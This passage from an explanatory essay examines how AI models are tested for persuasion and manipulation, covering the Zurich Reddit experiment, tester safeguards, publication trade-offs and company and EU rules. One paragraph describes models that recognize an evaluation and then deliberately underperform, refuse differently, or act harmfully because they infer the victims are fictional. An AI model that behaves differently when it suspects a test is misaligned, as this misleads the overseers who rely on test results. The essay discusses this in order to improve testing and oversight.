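As a safer alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. Such a test can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, so it doesn't fully replace a live experiment. But the Zurich team could have asked the moderators before running one, and the moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Users could then have volunteered to receive some AI replies over several months without knowing which ones. They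 would probably have been more suspicious than usual, but equally suspicious of human and AI replies, so the comparison would still have been fair.

Despite its faults, the draft is rare evidence of how people respond to AI arguments when they don't know they are in a study. It is weak evidence about movements, because giving a delta requires no sacrifice and the people who gave one had asked to be persuaded.

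### Safeguards and their costs

A helpful-only model would be as useful to a real influence operation as it is to testers, so companies have to limit who can use it. Anthropic says it protects its models with two-party controls, runs its own tests on its own infrastructure and, where possible, stores nothing that outside testers enter or receive. Storing nothing keeps dangerous plans off the company's servers but leaves fewer records for anyone checking the test later.

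A plan written for an invented country is harder to reuse because it names no real politicians or neighborhoods, though its general strategy might still work elsewhere. An invented country, like a simulated public, also contains only the grievances that somebody wrote into it. A real town from decades ago would be messier, but the outcomes of its disputes might be in the model's training data.

Fictional settings also make a test easier to recognize. A model that identifies a prompt as a likely test might refuse a task it would carry out for a real user, and so appear safer than it is. It might also infer that the victims are not real and do something it would normally refuse, or it might deliberately underperform. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats a model's ability to recognize an evaluation as a possible source of risk, and counts deliberate underperformance as deception.

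OpenAI treats what a model achieves in one round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities. That is sensible for capabilities but not for refusals, because a model that suspects a test could refuse more or less often than it would in real use. Testers could write the same task in several versions, from an obvious exercise to a realistic request, and see whether the refusal rate changes. A large change would mean that results from the obvious version are weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

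Outside reviewers should examine a test before it starts and have the power to stop it, which the Zurich committee apparently lacked. The reviewers should include people from the kind of group the test concerns. A union organizer, for example, would notice that a plan describes an easy way to break up a strike committee, which an engineer checking for real names might miss.

### How much to publish

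Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) links to the full method and data for its political bias test, so outsiders can repeat the test, but it gives only summary results for the influence-campaign test. The difference makes sense because a detailed plan to discourage people from voting is harmful in a way that a set of questions about political bias is not.

The case for disclosing more is still strong. A company that writes the test, runs it, grades it and withholds the details is asking the public to trust it at every step. Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks were too easy, the grading was generous, or the model failed at something essential. The company could also benefit from either result, since a low score makes a model look safe to sell and a high one makes it look impressive.

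Much of the missing information would help an operator very little. Companies could publish the average score on each type of task, how well people did on the same tasks, and descriptions of common failures. If Anthropic did this, readers could see whether its nearly saturated scores include the points for earning people's trust.

Regulators could check the details that companies don't publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the EU code, companies can show that a test is reproducible by securely giving its data and code to the EU's AI Office. They can then leave sensitive details out of the public summary. This is a reasonable compromise if the office has enough experts to use the material. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting doubted that it did, and backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

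Researchers also need to decide what to publish before they begin, because they may not be able to withdraw results later. The Zurich team removed public access to its draft, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy and now links to it. The Decoder reported that the moderators had feared publication would encourage similar experiments.

### Who requires tests for manipulation

| Source of the rules | Latest version | Threshold for manipulation | Assessment before release |
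|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Final text of 2025 | Companies define their own | Required of companies that follow the code |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | One, which it calls exploratory | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model |
| Anthropic | Compliance framework of December 2025, which now covers manipulation | Two tiers | Yes, with results in its system cards |
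| OpenAI | Governance framework of May 2026 | None yet | Prefers monitoring after release |

The EU has the broadest rules. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced models to assess serious risks to society, and they can comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The code covers attempts to use persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies must always assess this risk, along with those from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Enforcement for these models began on August 2, 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

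The code also calls for *external validity*, meaning that a test's results should be a fair guide to what happens outside it. Companies can show this partly by documenting how the test differs from the real world, and a simulated campaign would differ in many ways.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and if this would probably add to severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The comparison makes this a test of uplift. The company recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond. That may be true of a movement that takes months to build, but it is much less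 likely to be true of a false rumor spread just before an election.

Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the updated framework still has limited external accountability.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, its summary of the risks did not mention manipulation, but its transparency page, updated in July 2026, does. Manipulation is still not among the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. The change may therefore be due more to regulation than to a new judgment about the danger, although Anthropic has published more detailed results on influence campaigns than the other two companies' frameworks require.

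In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework (Marchetti, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). It included manipulation again as a risk in its governance framework of May 2026, which explains how it complies with the EU code and a Californian law. That document covers influence operations and election interference, but it sets capability levels only for other risks, such as cyberattacks. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

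OpenAI argues that monitoring users after release is a better way to deal with influence operations than testing models beforehand. OpenAI has a good case, since its investigators have found real campaigns, and a campaign's success depends on accounts and audiences that a model test can't include. But monitoring starts only once people can misuse the model, and it can't cover open-weight models. It may also fall short of the EU code, which expects companies to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market.

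A company could satisfy all of these rules without testing whether its model can find a latent grievance. The rules concern distorting or changing what people believe, and a truthful campaign to bring back a bus distorts nothing. Not treating honest organizing as a danger is reasonable, but a government could also use a model to find and arrest the first people to complain. It wouldn't need to manipulate anyone to do this, so a manipulation test could miss the danger completely.
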